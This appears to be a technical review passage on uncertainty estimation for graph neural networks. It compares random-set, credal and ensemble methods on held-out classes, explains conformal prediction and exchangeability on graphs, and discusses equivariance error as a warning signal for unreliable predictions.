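*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that assign probability to sets of classes as well as to single classes. If a network gives 0.5 to "car", 0.1 to "van" and 0.4 to "car or van", the probability of a car lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The width of this interval, 0.4, measures the epistemic uncertainty. To make a single prediction, the network splits the 0.4 for "car or van" equally, giving 0.7 for a car and 0.3 for a van.

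Both studies hid some classes during training and checked whether nodes from those classes received higher uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a node from a hidden class scored higher than one from a familiar class, so random guessing would give 50. In each cell, the first number uses aleatoric uncertainty (or, for random sets, the entropy of the single prediction), and the second uses the method's epistemic measure.

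| Data set | Neighbours usually share a label | Ensemble | Credal, all layers | Random-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | No | 74.0 / 30.2 | 72.4 / 77.7 | 84.2 / 84.1 |
| Squirrel | No | 58.3 / 59.1 | 73.9 / 77.0 | 63.6 / 63.6 |
| ArXiv, by year | No | 58.2 / 65.5 | 65.8 / 63.8 | 70.2 / 69.4 |
| Patents, by date | No | 48.2 / 60.4 | 70.8 / 60.1 | 49.3 / 42.1 |
| Coauthor | Yes | 95.3 / 94.8 | 86.6 / 70.9 | 85.7 / 74.6 |
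| Reddit2 | Yes | 58.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 67.3 | 67.4 / 66.9 |

The ensemble's disagreement worked very well on Coauthor, a network of researchers in different fields, but on Chameleon it was lower for hidden classes than for familiar ones in about 70 percent of cases. GNNSafe, which relies on neighbours being similar, also depended on the graph, scoring 94.8 on Coauthor and 27.4 on Patents. Combining evidence across edges makes unfamiliar nodes easier to distinguish when neighbours share a label, because whole regions of the graph are then either familiar or unfamiliar. Otherwise, it mixes familiar nodes with unfamiliar ones.

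Credal and random-set networks were generally better than ensembles when neighbours had different labels, but neither was best everywhere. The more useful of the two measures also varied between data sets, and a user without examples of the hidden classes cannot know which to choose. CaGCN, a method that only recalibrates a trained network's confidence, scored 96.4 on Coauthor and 91.1 on Reddit2, well above both new methods. Chameleon and Squirrel are also imperfect tests because duplicate nodes leak information from the training set into the test set.

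Woodley and colleagues also tested random sets on graphs of road scenes, with nodes for cars, pedestrians and other road users, and compared them with a standard output layer on the same graph network. On the ROAD data, both versions classified about 75 percent of the familiar objects correctly, but random sets lowered the calibration error from 0.178 to 0.132. On nuScenes, random sets raised accuracy from 41.8 to 59.3 percent. However, the random-set versions trained for more passes over the data (30 against 20 on ROAD and 80 against 60 on nuScenes), and the nuScenes test set had only 38 graphs. When all the ROAD classes were familiar, the standard version was slightly better calibrated.

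### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction can turn any model's predictions into intervals with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a trained model has absolute errors e₁ to e₉₉ on 99 labelled examples that were not used in training. Let q be the 90th smallest of these errors. For a new example with prediction ŷ, the interval is

ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

If the new example is exchangeable with the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The error therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the correct answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although the intervals will then be wide.

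Exchangeability means that the joint probability of all the examples stays the same when they are reordered. This is a permutation symmetry of the data source, not of the network. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but an out-of-distribution input is generally not exchangeable with them. If all 99 molecules have at most 20 atoms, the interval for a molecule with 200 atoms has no guarantee.

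Graphs can violate exchangeability even without such a shift, because a node's label and features depend on its neighbours. Park, Song and Lim (2026) note in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* that recent work has weakened the assumption for graphs, but that the results remain sensitive to differences between nodes, such as between hubs and ordinary nodes. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 10 percent of the nodes are hubs, intervals that contain the correct value for 45 percent of the hubs and 95 percent of the other nodes still contain it for 90 percent of all nodes.

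Park and colleagues train a graph network to produce intervals directly, with one output for the predicted value and another for the half-width of the interval. The training loss penalises a success rate that differs from the target, correct values that fall outside their intervals, and wide intervals. On 19 real and synthetic data sets, the success rate was on average 22 percent higher than for competing methods, and the intervals were 50 percent narrower.

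The success rate provably approaches the target as the number of nodes grows if the predictions and half-widths converge to the right values and the noise at different nodes is only weakly related. These assumptions include much of what a user would want to verify, and they are least plausible far from the training data.

### Equivariance error as a warning signal

If a network has learned its symmetry from data, its equivariance error on a new input is another clue to how reliable its predictions are, and a user can measure it without knowing the correct answer. Domina and colleagues define this error, A, as the standard deviation of the outputs over the whole group, after each output is transformed back to the original orientation. If the correct answer is equivariant, A² is the part of the mean squared error that averaging over the orbit would remove, so the root-mean-square error over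 the orbit is at least A. For example, if a network predicts 3 for an image and 5 for its mirror image, A is 1, and the root-mean-square error is at least 1 for any correct answer that the two images share. A large equivariance error therefore proves that the predictions are poor for at least some orientations. A small one doesn't show that they are accurate, because if the correct answer in this example is 10, the root-mean-square error is 6.1 although A is still 1.

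In practice the two are usually highly correlated, according to Domina and colleagues, who found a similar pattern outside chemistry, in a network that classifies points along particle tracks in a neutrino detector. Rotating an event usually left the classes unchanged. The exceptions were mostly at branching points and in small structures, where the classification was unreliable anyway.

Abbott and colleagues tested the signal on PET's spectra. For every poorly predicted spectrum, they repeated the prediction with the molecule in 24 random orientations. These spectra depended on orientation more than ten times as strongly as well-predicted ones did. The signal also helped locate errors within a spectrum. In 44 of 61 infrared spectra, the strong peak furthest from its correct height was among the three most sensitive to orientation, compared with 14 expected by chance. The same was true of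 105 of 126 Raman spectra, compared with 57 expected by chance.

The asymmetry probably did not cause the errors, since averaging over orientations clearly improved the result for only one molecule, whose score for agreement with the correct spectrum rose from 0.89 to 0.96. For one fluorinated molecule, the score for the Raman spectrum ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on orientation, but the average over all orientations was no closer to the correct spectrum.

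An exactly equivariant network has A = 0 for every input, including those it gets wrong. MACE made large errors on carboxylic acids after training mainly on alcohols and aldehydes, and rotating the acids would not have revealed any of these errors. Users of such networks have to rely on other signals, such as the distance between features or disagreement within an ensemble. Those signals are also constant over each orbit, so computing them at more orientations adds no information.

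An unconstrained network can fail to learn a signal too. When PET failed to learn the electron-density component of angular order 8, its predictions shrank towards zero. Because rotation leaves zero unchanged, the equivariance error fell during training even though the prediction error did not improve.
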